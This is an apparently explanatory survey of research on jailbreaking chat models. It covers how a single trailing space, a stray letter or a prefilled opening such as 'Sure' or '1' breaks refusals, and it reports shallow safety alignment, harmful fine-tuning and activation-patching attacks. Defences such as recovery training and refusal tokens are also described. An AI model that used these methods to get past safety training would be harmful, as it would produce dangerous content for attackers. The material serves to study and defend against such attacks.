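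This can't be the full explanation, though, because Llama-2 uses the same tokenizer as Vicuna, and its rate stayed at 0 percent while Vicuna's reached 100 percent. The two models also share their general training, since Vicuna v1.5, the version in this study, is built on Llama-2's base model. They differ in their later chat training. The shared training text may make a digit likely to come next, but chat training must determine whether that tendency overrides a refusal.

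### Adding "1" to closed models

Adding the digit itself tests the second half of the explanation more directly than adding a space, because the digit starts the list. Lin and colleagues did this by prefilling the answers of two commercial models. With nothing added, Claude-3.5-Sonnet answered none of the 100 requests and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 19. With "1" added, Claude answered 28 and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 58. Starting a list therefore weakened refusal in both models, though Claude still refused most of the requests.

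Adding a space had no harmful effect on either model. Claude stayed at 0 and GPT-3.5 fell from 19 to 15. The figure for Claude may not come from a real test, since Anthropic rejects prefills that end in a space and Lin and colleagues don't explain how they sent one.

A different doubt about GPT-3.5 is whether it was continuing the prefilled text at all. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a help page from the time of Claude 3.5, called prefilling a "unique ability" of Claude. That is a vendor's description of its own product, but the results give it some support. Prefilling "Sure" raised Claude's rate to 68 percent but lowered GPT-3.5's from 19 to 14, which would be odd if GPT-3.5 was continuing an answer that began with "Sure". OpenAI's interface may have passed the added text to the model as a finished message. In that case, the rise from 19 to 58 is still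 a real effect of one character, but not an effect on the first token of an answer.

### Checking the first tokens

If the list explanation is right, adding a space should make a model's first token a number. Lin and colleagues recorded the type of token that nine models produced first for each of the 100 requests, with and without the space. The table shows these results beside the share of numbers that follow lone spaces when each model's tokenizer splits web text. All figures are percentages.

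| Model | Numbers after a lone space in web text | First token, nothing added | First token, space added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco-7B | 96 | letters 100 | numbers 98, whitespace 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | whitespace 100 | numbers 97, other 3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 96 | letters 100 | numbers 82, other 14, letters 4 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 97 | letters 72, whitespace 28 | letters 82, other 18 |
| Falcon-7B | 53 | whitespace 86, other 14 | punctuation 100 |
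| Llama-7B | 96 | whitespace 100 | whitespace 100 |
| MPT-7B | 96 | other 100 | whitespace 100 |
| Llama-2-7B | 96 | whitespace 100 | letters 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | other 100 | other 100 |

No model began an answer with a number when the prompt was unchanged. With the space, Guanaco, Mistral and Vicuna nearly always did, as predicted. The other six never did. ChatGLM's rate of harmful answers went from 8 to 62 percent while most of its first tokens remained letters or words, so for this model the explanation fails. The most awkward case is Llama-7B, which went from 1 to 92 percent although its first token was whitespace every time, with or without the added space. Whatever changed in its answers did not show up in the type of the first token. (If this row does describe a base model, the case against the explanation is weaker, but so is the evidence that a space broke its refusals.)

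The preprint claimed that all the models except Llama-2 and Llama-3 tended to produce numbers after the space. The published version more fairly says "several" did, but it still treats the pattern as support for the general explanation, and three models out of nine is weak support. The Falcon result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own worked example. In the first-token data, Falcon opens with punctuation every time, but in the example a newline is the most likely first token both without the space (65 percent) and with it (87 percent).

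Answers that began with a number were not always harmful. Mistral began 97 of its 100 answers with a number, but the script counted only 58 of the 100 as harmful, so at least 39 must have opened with a number and still contained a refusal phrase. This matches Claude's behaviour after a prefilled "1". All 100 of Vicuna's answers counted as harmful, though 18 of them did not begin with a number.

The researchers also compared the 5, 10, 30 and 100 most likely first tokens with and without the space. For most of the affected models, the two lists overlapped little, so the space changed the model's predictions broadly rather than just moving one token above another. For Llama-2 and Llama-3, the lists of 100 were almost identical. But a large change in predictions does not by itself make a model stop refusing. MPT had one of the smallest overlaps, yet the space raised its attack success rate by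 only 6 points. Lin and colleagues list MPT among the models with the highest attack success rates, but their own results contradict this.

### Losing the usual opening of a refusal

A somewhat different explanation fits more of these results. Many refusals open with "I", which the model normally produces as a single token that includes the leading space. If the prompt already ends in a space, that token would create a double space, and the bare "I" is just as unfamiliar in that position. A trailing space should therefore make "I" as unlikely as "one" became in the GPT-2 proverb.

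On this view, the space works by making the usual opening of a refusal unlikely. The model then starts with something else it has learned to predict, such as a digit in Vicuna or punctuation in Falcon. Lin and colleagues emphasize lists and do not test this explanation. A simple test would be to measure the probability of "I" with and without the space, but the published data only group first tokens by type, so they don't show whether ChatGLM's answers still opened with "I" or with another word.

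The preprint also gives a mathematical argument about why the last token of the prompt, where the model starts predicting, can have so much influence. In a simplified attention head, a last token with representation $s$ gives an earlier token $q$ the weight

$$A(q) = \frac{e^{s^\top H q}}{\sum_r e^{s^\top H x_r}}$$

where $H$ is a matrix that training has fixed and the sum runs over all the tokens $x_r$, including the last one itself. Suppose that $q$ is the word "phishing", which the model has to notice in order to refuse. If $s$ is such that $s^\top H q = 0$, the top of the fraction is 1. The bottom contains the term $e^{s^\top H s}$, which grows without limit as $s$ is scaled up, so the weight on "phishing" can be made as small as one likes. The last token then attends almost entirely to itself.

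Lin and colleagues prove that a suitable $s$ exists if $H$ is positive definite (which guarantees that $s^\top H s > 0$) and the representation has more dimensions than there are words to ignore. A character added earlier in the prompt cannot have this effect in this model, because it can only dilute the weights that the last token gives to everything else.

The proof is about a vector that an attacker could choose freely. In a trained model, each token's representation is already fixed, the matrices need not be positive definite, and information passes through many heads and layers. The proof does not show that a space is the kind of token it describes. Ben-Tov and colleagues later found that suffixes discovered by search draw attention away from the harmful request, but nobody seems to have measured this for a single space.

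### Llama-2 and the attempt at repair

Lin and colleagues contradict themselves on Llama-2. In one passage they write that neither Llama-2 nor Llama-3 shows a shift in the type of its first token, which they consider consistent with the low attack success rates. Their data show no such shift for Llama-3, but Llama-2's first token changes from whitespace to a letter or word in every case, and a later passage describes this change.

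The change is probably harmless. Llama-2 normally begins every answer with a space and then writes its first word, so a space after the template is a normal place for it to continue from. If someone has already typed the space, the model only has to write the word, and the user would see much the same refusal. This would also explain how the first token can change completely while the list of likely tokens hardly changes, since the same candidates could swap places.

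Lin and colleagues suspected that some step in Llama-2's fine-tuning had produced this behavior, and they tried to reproduce it in Vicuna-7B. They fine-tuned two copies with ten passes through 1,000 examples from LIMA, a general collection of instructions and good answers. They left the examples unchanged for the first copy and put a space token in front of each one for the second. When the prompt ended with a space, the first copy answered 99 percent of harmful requests and the copy trained with spaces answered 23 percent.

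Both copies saw the same examples, so fine-tuning in general can't explain the difference. Since LIMA isn't a collection of refusals, the second copy learned mainly how ordinary answers continue after a lone space, yet most of its existing refusals came back. This is the paper's best evidence that the failure comes from which tokens the model has seen together. It supports the lost-opening explanation at least as well as the list explanation.

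The defence was limited. The 23 percent rate is far above Vicuna's original base rate of 3 percent, and the paper gives no base rate for the fine-tuned copies, so some of the remaining failures may come from the fine-tuning itself. Other punctuation marks still worked as attacks on the repaired model, though the paper doesn't say how well, so training against one character apparently doesn't protect against others. A natural extension is to train on many openings at once, as the later defence *INSEP* (2026) does with a pool of 86 agreeing phrases in different layouts, including numbered and bulleted steps. Each harmful request gets a randomly chosen phrase at every training step, and the model learns to refuse regardless.

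### Letters, punctuation and glitch tokens

The researchers tested about twenty whitespace and punctuation characters, and the space had the most consistent effect. According to the preprint, the effects varied widely between models. One punctuation mark added 88 points to Vicuna's rate but only 12 to Mistral's. A question mark made two models refuse more often, cutting Mistral's rate from 21 to 12 percent and Guanaco's from 36 to 21. Falcon answered nearly everything after almost any character, which means little because its base rate was already high.

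The researchers also looked for a token that worked better than the space by running GCG, the suffix search from 2023, with a suffix of only one token. The search kept switching between candidates, and the five it chose most often reached between 12 and 81 percent on Vicuna, all less than the space. Part of the problem was that the search aimed for an answer beginning with "Sure, here is", while many harmful answers begin differently, such as with a numbered list.

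Trying single-character tokens one after another was more productive. The preprint lists 23 characters found this way on Vicuna, 22 of which broke its refusals on at least 99 percent of requests. Most come from non-Latin alphabets. A space had barely affected MPT, but the listed characters that its tokenizer keeps as single tokens succeeded on 96 to 100 percent of requests. They worked on 51 to 91 percent of requests to ChatGLM and on up to 37 percent of requests to Llama-2, which had been immune to the space.

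The researchers had picked those 23 for their success on Vicuna. For a cleaner test of transfer, they chose characters without looking at any answers. For each tokenizer, they took the 20 characters that appear most often in the middle of longer tokens, which are mostly common letters. They reasoned that such characters, like the space, rarely stand alone. These characters produced success rates of 96 percent or more on Guanaco and MPT, 57 to 89 percent on ChatGLM, and 17 to 100 percent on Vicuna. Rates never exceeded 13 percent on Llama-2 or 3 percent on Llama-3.

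Letters are a problem for the explanation based on lists. When the researchers checked which tokens follow the characters that GCG had found, these were usually numbers only with the Falcon and Llama-3 tokenizers. With ChatGLM, Llama-2 and Mistral, they were usually letters. A lone letter is normally part of a word, so a model whose prompt ends with one would be expected to finish the word. That would rule out most refusals as effectively as a digit does, without involving a list.

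Gibberish probably inflates these high rates more than it inflates the rates for the space, but Lin and colleagues do not say how much of it each character produced. The 100 percent rate for a stray letter on MPT could mean that the model gave useful answers to all 100 harmful requests, or that a large share of its output was word fragments and broken text.

These characters differ from glitch tokens, which are in the tokenizer's vocabulary but hardly appear in the model's training text, for instance because the developers fitted the tokenizer to different data. The model has learned almost nothing about a glitch token, so it behaves erratically after one. Lin and colleagues point out that many of their effective characters are very common in training text. The model has learned a great deal about what follows a lone space, and what it has learned makes a refusal less likely. Developers can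 search for glitch tokens automatically and remove them, but they can't remove the space, which every chat model needs. The difference is smaller for the non-Latin letters, which the preprint describes as not especially common in the training text.

### The effect on arithmetic

If the added space damaged a model's ability to read, it would also stop the model refusing, so the researchers tested for general damage. They gave Mistral-7B a few worked examples and the problems in GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. In the preprint, accuracy under strict marking was 38.7 percent without the space and 36.3 percent with it. Under looser marking, which accepts answers in other layouts, accuracy was 42.2 percent without the space and 40.9 percent with it.

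The test has just over 1,300 problems, so differences of one or two points could be partly chance. By comparison, the same model's rate of harmful answers rose by 37 points. Individual answers could still go badly wrong. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for two dollars each. Without the space, Mistral correctly answered that she makes 18 dollars. With it, the model multiplied all the numbers together and got 384.

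The space seems to disrupt refusal much more than reasoning, at least in this model. But the comparison probably makes the model's reasoning look somewhat more robust than it is. The worked examples in the reasoning prompt show how an answer should begin, which may help the model answer correctly despite the extra space, and the harmful requests included nothing similar.

### No repeat on newer models

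These results all come from models released between 2023 and mid-2024. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the single-character test on models from 2025 or 2026. Outsiders can't run it on recent Claude models because those models don't accept prefilled answers. They can run it on open models, and the researchers needed only about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor to run all 100 requests with one character, so computing requirements don't explain the gap.

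The closest later work uses longer additions. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on recent open models and got harmful answers from every model, often on more than 95 percent of requests. They counted a request as broken if any opening worked, so the figure is an upper bound for any single opening. The results show that current open models still depend heavily on how their answers begin, but leave open whether one character is enough to change the beginning.

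Stray whitespace still causes other kinds of failure. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a missing newline or a trailing space can make a model perform significantly worse in use than in training. Its developers now check automatically that the text format in use exactly matches the one in training. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026) reports a chat template that adds two newlines after a developer's instructions. The model produced malformed text when it tried to call several software tools at once, but the same instructions without the extra newlines produced a clean tool call. Neither report includes tests of refusals, so it remains unknown whether a single space would still break them in a model of this generation.

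## Refusal decided in the first few tokens, 2024 to 2025

A trailing space changes a model's predictions at one position, but the answer that follows can run to hundreds of tokens. One token can change the whole answer only if the rest of the answer depends heavily on its opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that current chat models have this dependence. They named the weakness shallow safety alignment, because safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. They worked mostly with Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, comparing each base model with its safety-trained chat version. They chose these models because they considered their safety training the closest to that of leading commercial models.

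### Measuring the change at each token

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token are when both receive the same text. At position *t* of an answer, the divergence between the chat model and the base model is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

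where *x* is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that position, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the two models agree completely, the divergence is zero. To take a made-up case with only two possible tokens, if safety training raises the refusal token from 10 to 95 percent, the divergence is about 2. If it raises the token from 60 to 65 percent, the divergence is about 0.005.

To compare the base and chat models on harmful answers, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 answer the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, a public test set. They then fed each instruction and its harmful answer to both models and compared the predictions at every token. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a few words of a harmful answer are in place, the chat model predicts the next word much as the base model does.

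Part of this pattern probably has nothing to do with safety. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2024) had already found, in contexts unrelated to harm, that base and chat models differ less as an answer gets longer. Text also becomes easier to predict as it goes on, which brings two models' predictions closer together whatever their training. So the divergence curve alone is fairly weak evidence that safety training in particular acts mainly on the first few tokens. The experiments in which the researchers changed the opening of the answer are stronger evidence.

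### Giving each model the other's opening

Qi and colleagues first gave the base models the opening words of a refusal and let them continue. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful. These are the shares of harmful answers, in percent:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
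| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Without a supplied opening, the chat versions scored 0 and 2.1 percent, so the longest opening brought the base models close to them, although "I apologize" left a real gap. The base models had no training in refusal, but their training text contains many people who begin this way and then don't help. Safety training could achieve most of its visible effect just by making such openings likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of the harmful instructions, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" on 96.7 percent.

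In the opposite experiment, the researchers started the chat model's answer with the first tokens of a harmful one. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had answered essentially none of the requests, gave harmful answers to 42.1 percent after 5 such tokens and 51.5 percent after 10. The rate then levelled off, reaching 56.1 percent after 20 tokens and 57.0 percent after 40. The researchers left out the system prompt, and leaving it out generally makes this attack more successful.

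The levelling off fits their account, since most of the damage comes from the first five tokens, but those tokens don't decide everything. After 40 tokens of harmful text, the model still failed to produce a fully harmful answer in 43 percent of cases. Some of those would have failed with any model, since even the base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to only 68.6 percent of the plain requests. But the chat model may also have kept some ability to refuse after a harmful answer had begun.

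### An illustrative example with two tokens

A small calculation shows how a modest change in scores can reverse a long answer. The numbers are invented. Suppose the model can open its answer in only two ways, with a refusal token or a compliant one, and the refusal token's score (its logit) is 3 higher. With two options, the softmax formula depends only on the gap *g* between the scores:

$$P(\text{refusal opening}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

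A gap of 3 gives the refusal token a probability of about 95 percent. If an extra character moves the gap by 5 in favour of compliance, the refusal token falls 2 behind and its probability drops to about 12 percent.

The chance of a harmful answer is the chance of a compliant opening multiplied by the chance that the model continues from it. If a shallowly aligned model continues 95 percent of the time, the extra character raises the chance of a harmful answer from about 5 percent to 84 percent. For a model that returns to a refusal 95 percent of the time, the chance would reach only about 4 percent, even though its first token was just as easy to change.

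The size of the original gap matters too. With a gap of 10, the same shift of 5 would leave the refusal opening at 99.3 percent probability. Under greedy decoding, a model with a gap of 3 and a model with a gap of 10 both refuse every time, so a test without an attack cannot tell them apart. This may partly explain why Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama-2 refused as reliably as the original but broke much faster, though nobody seems to have measured either model's gap.

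Random sampling creates another weakness. When about 95 percent of answers open with a refusal, someone who samples twenty answers has roughly a 62 percent chance of seeing at least one that opens with compliance. Qi and colleagues tested an existing attack that adds nothing to the prompt but tries many sampling settings and keeps the most harmful output. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 54.9 percent of the requests in HEx-PHI and 84.3 percent of those in another collection, MaliciousInstruct.

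### Training on answers that recover

Developers can train a model not to continue after a bad opening. Qi and colleagues built training examples in which the answer starts with part of a harmful response and then switches, often mid-sentence, to an ordinary refusal. These answers are not natural English, and a person writing example answers would be unlikely to produce them.

They used 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer *h* and a refusal *r*. In half of the training draws the refusal came first, as usual. In the other half it came after the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, with *k* drawn evenly from 1 to 100. They mixed in harmless requests *x'* with the chat model's own original answers *y'*, to keep its ordinary behaviour in place. The loss was

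$$L = -0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term rewards a refusal even though harmful text precedes it. Since the researchers had no access to Meta's training process, they applied this to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of training a model from the start. These are the attack success rates before and after, in percent:

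| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Many sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Many sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The training also increased the divergence from the base model over the later tokens of harmful answers, as intended. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. That comparison doesn't test for over-refusal.

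On the HEx-PHI requests, the improvement was largest where the attack most resembled the training. That attack supplied the opening of a harmful answer, as the training had, though the requests were new and the harmful text came from a different model. Suffixes found by search still worked on nearly one request in five. The researchers ran the search afresh on each model and averaged the three best of ten attempts, which is a tougher test than reusing old suffixes. But the search still aimed for an agreeing opening, which the model had been trained to retreat from. Qi and colleagues accept that adaptive attacks may get through.

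They did not test stray characters. If a trailing space works by pushing the model into a numbered list, recovery training should help, because the model would have learned to abandon harmful lists after the first few words.

### Protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning

Companies often let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, which can quickly remove refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. The updates changed the predictions for the first tokens most, because those predictions had differed most from the new data.

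Fine-tuning on harmless data can have a milder version of the same effect. Chat training makes a model confident about openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but database queries and dialogue summaries usually begin with the answer. Training on them therefore greatly changes the model's predictions for the first tokens, which may also disturb refusal openings. Ten updates on dialogue summaries brought the harmful rate to 22.1 percent, close to the rate after more than 600.

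The second remedy is a fine-tuning loss that resists change at the opening:

$$L = -\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

$P_{\text{chat}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at each position. The formula is easier to follow through its effect on the updates. If *R* is the ratio of the new probability of a training token to its old one, the loss multiplies the usual update for that token by

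$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+R^{\beta_t}}$$

At the start, *R* is 1 and the update has its normal size. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as before, its updates are 2 percent of normal size if it is the third token in the answer and 89 percent if it is the thirtieth. The model can therefore keep learning the customer's task in the rest of the answer while the first few tokens stay close to the original model's.

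In the main results, this cut the harmful rate after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples from 88.9 to 4.6 percent for Llama-2, and from 81.6 to 1.9 percent for Gemma. However, the constrained runs also used a warm-up, meaning that the updates started small and grew over the first ten steps, and the standard runs in that comparison did not. A further experiment in the paper separates the two changes for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The figures are harmful answers in percent:

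| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Examples of an "obedient" identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| Hidden trigger phrase, phrase present | 90.9 | 80.5 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

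The constraint helps substantially against deliberately harmful data, usually together with the warm-up. For dialogue summaries, nearly all of the gain comes from the warm-up, which is useful in practice because any developer could add it to ordinary fine-tuning. This also makes the harmless cases weaker evidence for the constraint than the main comparison suggests.

The constraint has to be uneven across token positions to be useful. With a weak setting of 0.1 at every position, the harmful examples still broke the model 86.2 percent of the time. A strong setting of 2 at every position cut that to 0.5 percent, but after training on arithmetic problems the model solved only 2.1 percent of them, compared with 41.7 percent under standard fine-tuning and 37.4 percent under the uneven setting. This is the best evidence in the paper that the first few tokens need extra protection. The constraint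 only helps a company that runs the fine-tuning itself, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can choose a different loss.

### The tokens before the answer

Before a model predicts the first token of an answer, it processes the request and the closing part of the chat template. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, looked for the safety decision in that closing part, which they call the template region. In Llama-3, it consists of a marker that ends the user's message, a header containing the word "assistant", and a blank line. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the template text that follows the request can hold a summary of it. That text is also the same in every conversation. Leong and colleagues suspected that models had learned to rely on this summary when deciding whether to refuse, and they called this reliance template-anchored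 safety alignment.

They tested six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral families, with up to 9 billion parameters. Each harmful request had a harmless partner with the same number of tokens. When the request was harmful, many attention heads at the last position of the prompt gave less weight to the request and more to the template region. One head in Llama-3-8B, for example, attended to the noun "tea" in a harmless request but to the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful. In Llama-2, most of the attention withdrawn from the request went instead to the first token of the input, which often receives attention that has no other use.

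Attention alone doesn't prove that a model uses the information, so the researchers used activation patching. They ran the harmless request, saved the values each attention head took from each token, and substituted them during a run with the harmful request. They patched the template region and the request separately. A simple classifier on the final activations, about 98.7 percent accurate, then predicted whether the model would comply. Replacing the template values in a few heads moved the models strongly towards compliance, while replacing the request values had much less effect in most models.

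The request still matters. When the researchers replaced only its values, the template tokens kept a summary of the original harmful request, and the final position seems to get most of its information from that summary.

The next experiment used complete answers. While the models generated each answer, Leong and colleagues kept replacing the template values in a chosen share of heads with those from a harmless request, leaving the harmful request unchanged. The models then complied about as often as under established jailbreaks, or more often. The difference was clearest for the two Llama-3 models, which had resisted the other attacks better. One answer opened with "A simple math problem!", apparently a leftover from the harmless request, and then gave the harmful advice the user had asked for.

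Ordinary jailbreaks also seem to act on the template tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the researchers trained classifiers to detect signs of harm at each template position and layer. When an attack failed, the signal started low but rose steeply in the middle layers to the level of a plain harmful request, whereas when an attack succeeded, it rose only a little. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix found by search acts through the last template tokens.

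The template region may also help explain why a stray space broke Vicuna's refusals only after the assistant marker. There, the space becomes the last token of the region. Safety training never included a space in that position, so it may not pass on the summary of the request in the usual way. Leong and colleagues did not test a space, so this explanation is an inference from their results.

They did look at one added character, a quotation mark at the end of the user's message, in Gemma-2-2B. Activations at the quotation mark had a strong causal effect on refusal in the middle layers, much like those at the template tokens, so the mark in effect extended the template region. It helped carry the signal of harm forward instead of blocking it. This evidence comes from a single pair of prompts, but it suggests that joining the template region isn't enough to break refusal and that the outcome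 depends on what the model has learned to do with the particular token.

Leong and colleagues also tried to make safety less dependent on the template. They took a classifier trained on a template position, ran it on the answer as the model wrote it, and pushed the activations back towards "harmful request" whenever the classifier detected harm. On Gemma-2-9B, this cut the success rate of AmpleGCG, which generates suffixes, from 62.3 to 5.7 percent, and that of PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, from 94.3 to 11.9 percent. On Llama-3-8B, AmpleGCG's rate fell from 29.6 to 3.1 percent and PAIR's from 56.6 to 16.2 percent. They report no test of whether the method caused over-refusal, and they describe it as a proof of concept that leaves the learned shortcut in place.

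### Why training might stop at the opening

The simplest reason is that people refuse at the start. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability in Large Language Models* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists this habit first among three causes. People don't write half a set of burglary instructions and then decline to help, so supervised fine-tuning contains no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues add that preference training is unlikely to fill the gap, because it scores the model's own answers. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model rarely gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalized there.

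The second cause Gu and colleagues give is the KL penalty in preference training, which grows as the model drifts from its earlier version. The penalty for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a model changes only its first few tokens, and the earlier version would have continued the refusal anyway, the remaining tokens add nothing to the penalty. A short change therefore earns the reward with the smallest penalty. However, the penalty is computed on answers that the model actually gives, so it would barely increase if the model also changed the later tokens of a harmful answer it never gives. The penalty makes a shallow change sufficient, but it does little to discourage a deeper one. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty.

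The third cause is token-by-token generation. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical argument for this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start from a language model's tendency to continue a text in the direction it has already taken. In the idealized case, beyond some point in an answer, the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, for any small $\epsilon$. A refusal that has begun "I cannot fulfill" is then almost certain to continue as a refusal, even before safety training. Training therefore has little to correct at those later positions, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the updates from them become correspondingly small, both in supervised fine-tuning and in direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes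 the concentration of updates on early tokens to the way developers train all such models.

Real models are some way from the ideal case. In Lyu and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they regard values around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. In supervised training, the gradient that raises the score of a token with probability *p* has size $1-p$. That is 0.99 for a refusal opening with a probability of 1 percent and still 0.5 for a later token at 50 percent. If the averages are typical of individual tokens, the model should keep learning something from later positions. The argument is therefore better at explaining why training would favour the opening than why it would leave the rest almost untouched.

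### Failures that depth does not explain

Lyu and colleagues found that a model could switch to harmful content even after a long stretch of refusal. They inserted a short harmful phrase at a random point in an ordinary refusal and let the model continue from there. They argue that the underlying weakness is the model's tendency to continue whatever text came last, which can be exploited at the start of an answer or anywhere else in it. Training a model to extend its refusals further would not remove that tendency. They propose training it to recover from harmful text at any point, which resembles Qi and colleagues' recovery examples but also covers harmful text in the middle of a refusal.

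A compliant opening is also not always enough to cause harm, as Mistral's refusals inside numbered lists show. When Ben-Tov and colleagues disconnected suffixes from the template tokens, most suffixes usually failed even when the answer began with agreement. The model's state before the answer begins therefore still matters after the first few tokens are fixed.

The model's internal signal of harm also persists as the answer goes on. Leong and colleagues' classifiers from the middle layers of the template region could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones over the first 50 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal grows stronger further into an answer, but is clear only when the researchers insert the assistant header again, and is much fainter at the last token the model wrote. "Shallow" therefore accurately describes how safety training changes the words a model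 writes, but it is a poor description of what the model represents internally, so a defence may only need to connect an existing signal to the output.

Developers can also move the point at which the model decides. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the request and then a decision token before it replies. Its divergence from the untrained version spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades, so an attacker can no longer defeat it just by replacing a standard refusal opening. But when the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. It still depended heavily on one early choice, made a few tokens later than before.

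## Tokens taught a safety meaning in training, 2024 to 2026

A safety-trained model refuses in ordinary words. "I" opens most refusals, but it also opens "I'd be happy to help", so software monitoring the output can't identify a refusal from that token alone. Since 2024, several research groups have trained models to use tokens that the developer has given a fixed safety role. The model generates some of these tokens before, during or after an answer, and the provider's software reads them. The provider adds others to the prompt, and training has made the model behave more safely when they are present.

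Many tokenizers include reserved tokens that ordinary text never produces, and developers can use one of these or add a new one. Unlike a stray space, such a token almost never appears in the model's training text, so a fairly small amount of further training can determine what it means.

### A token that announces a refusal

The simplest design puts the decision in front of the answer. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, added a "refuse" token before every refusal in their training data and a "respond" token before every other answer. They then used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With *c* as the added token, the loss for each example has two parts:

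$$L = -\log P(c \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x, c)$$

The first part trains the model to sort requests, and the second trains it to write an answer that matches the label. During use, the provider can let the model generate either token as it would any other, or insert the refuse token whenever its probability exceeds a threshold *T*. The second option changes the refusal rate without further training.

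Suppose a developer computes this probability for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. These invented counts show how many requests in each group the model would refuse:

| Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 96 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 35 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches 11 more of every 100 harmful requests and refuses 9 more of every 100 harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, the change would add far more wrong refusals than correct ones. If 1 request in 100 is harmful, then in every 10,000 requests it would catch 11 more harmful ones and refuse 891 more harmless ones.

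A threshold also can't change how the model ranks requests, so only more training can fix a wrong ranking. If "How do I kill a Python process?" has a probability of 0.2 and a disguised request for a phishing email has 0.15, any threshold low enough to stop the phishing email also blocks the Python question.

Jain and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on general conversations and on CoCoNot, a collection of about 10,000 refusals. CoCoNot covers dangerous requests, but also incomplete questions, unanswerable ones and tasks the model has no means of doing. It comes with about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which are harmless requests that resemble the ones to refuse. The test set had 1,000 requests that the model should refuse and 379 contrast requests that it should answer. A larger Llama model judged the answers. These are the refusal rates for the dangerous requests and the contrast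 requests, in percent:

| Training data and method | Dangerous requests refused | Contrast requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| General conversations only | 55.2 | 1.3 |
| With refusals | 99.2 | 31.8 |
| With refusals and the two tokens | 99.5 | 32.9 |
| With refusals and contrast examples | 99.2 | 18.2 |
| With refusals, contrast examples and the two tokens | 99.5 | 13.3 |
| The same model at a threshold of 0.1 | 100.0 | 22.8 |

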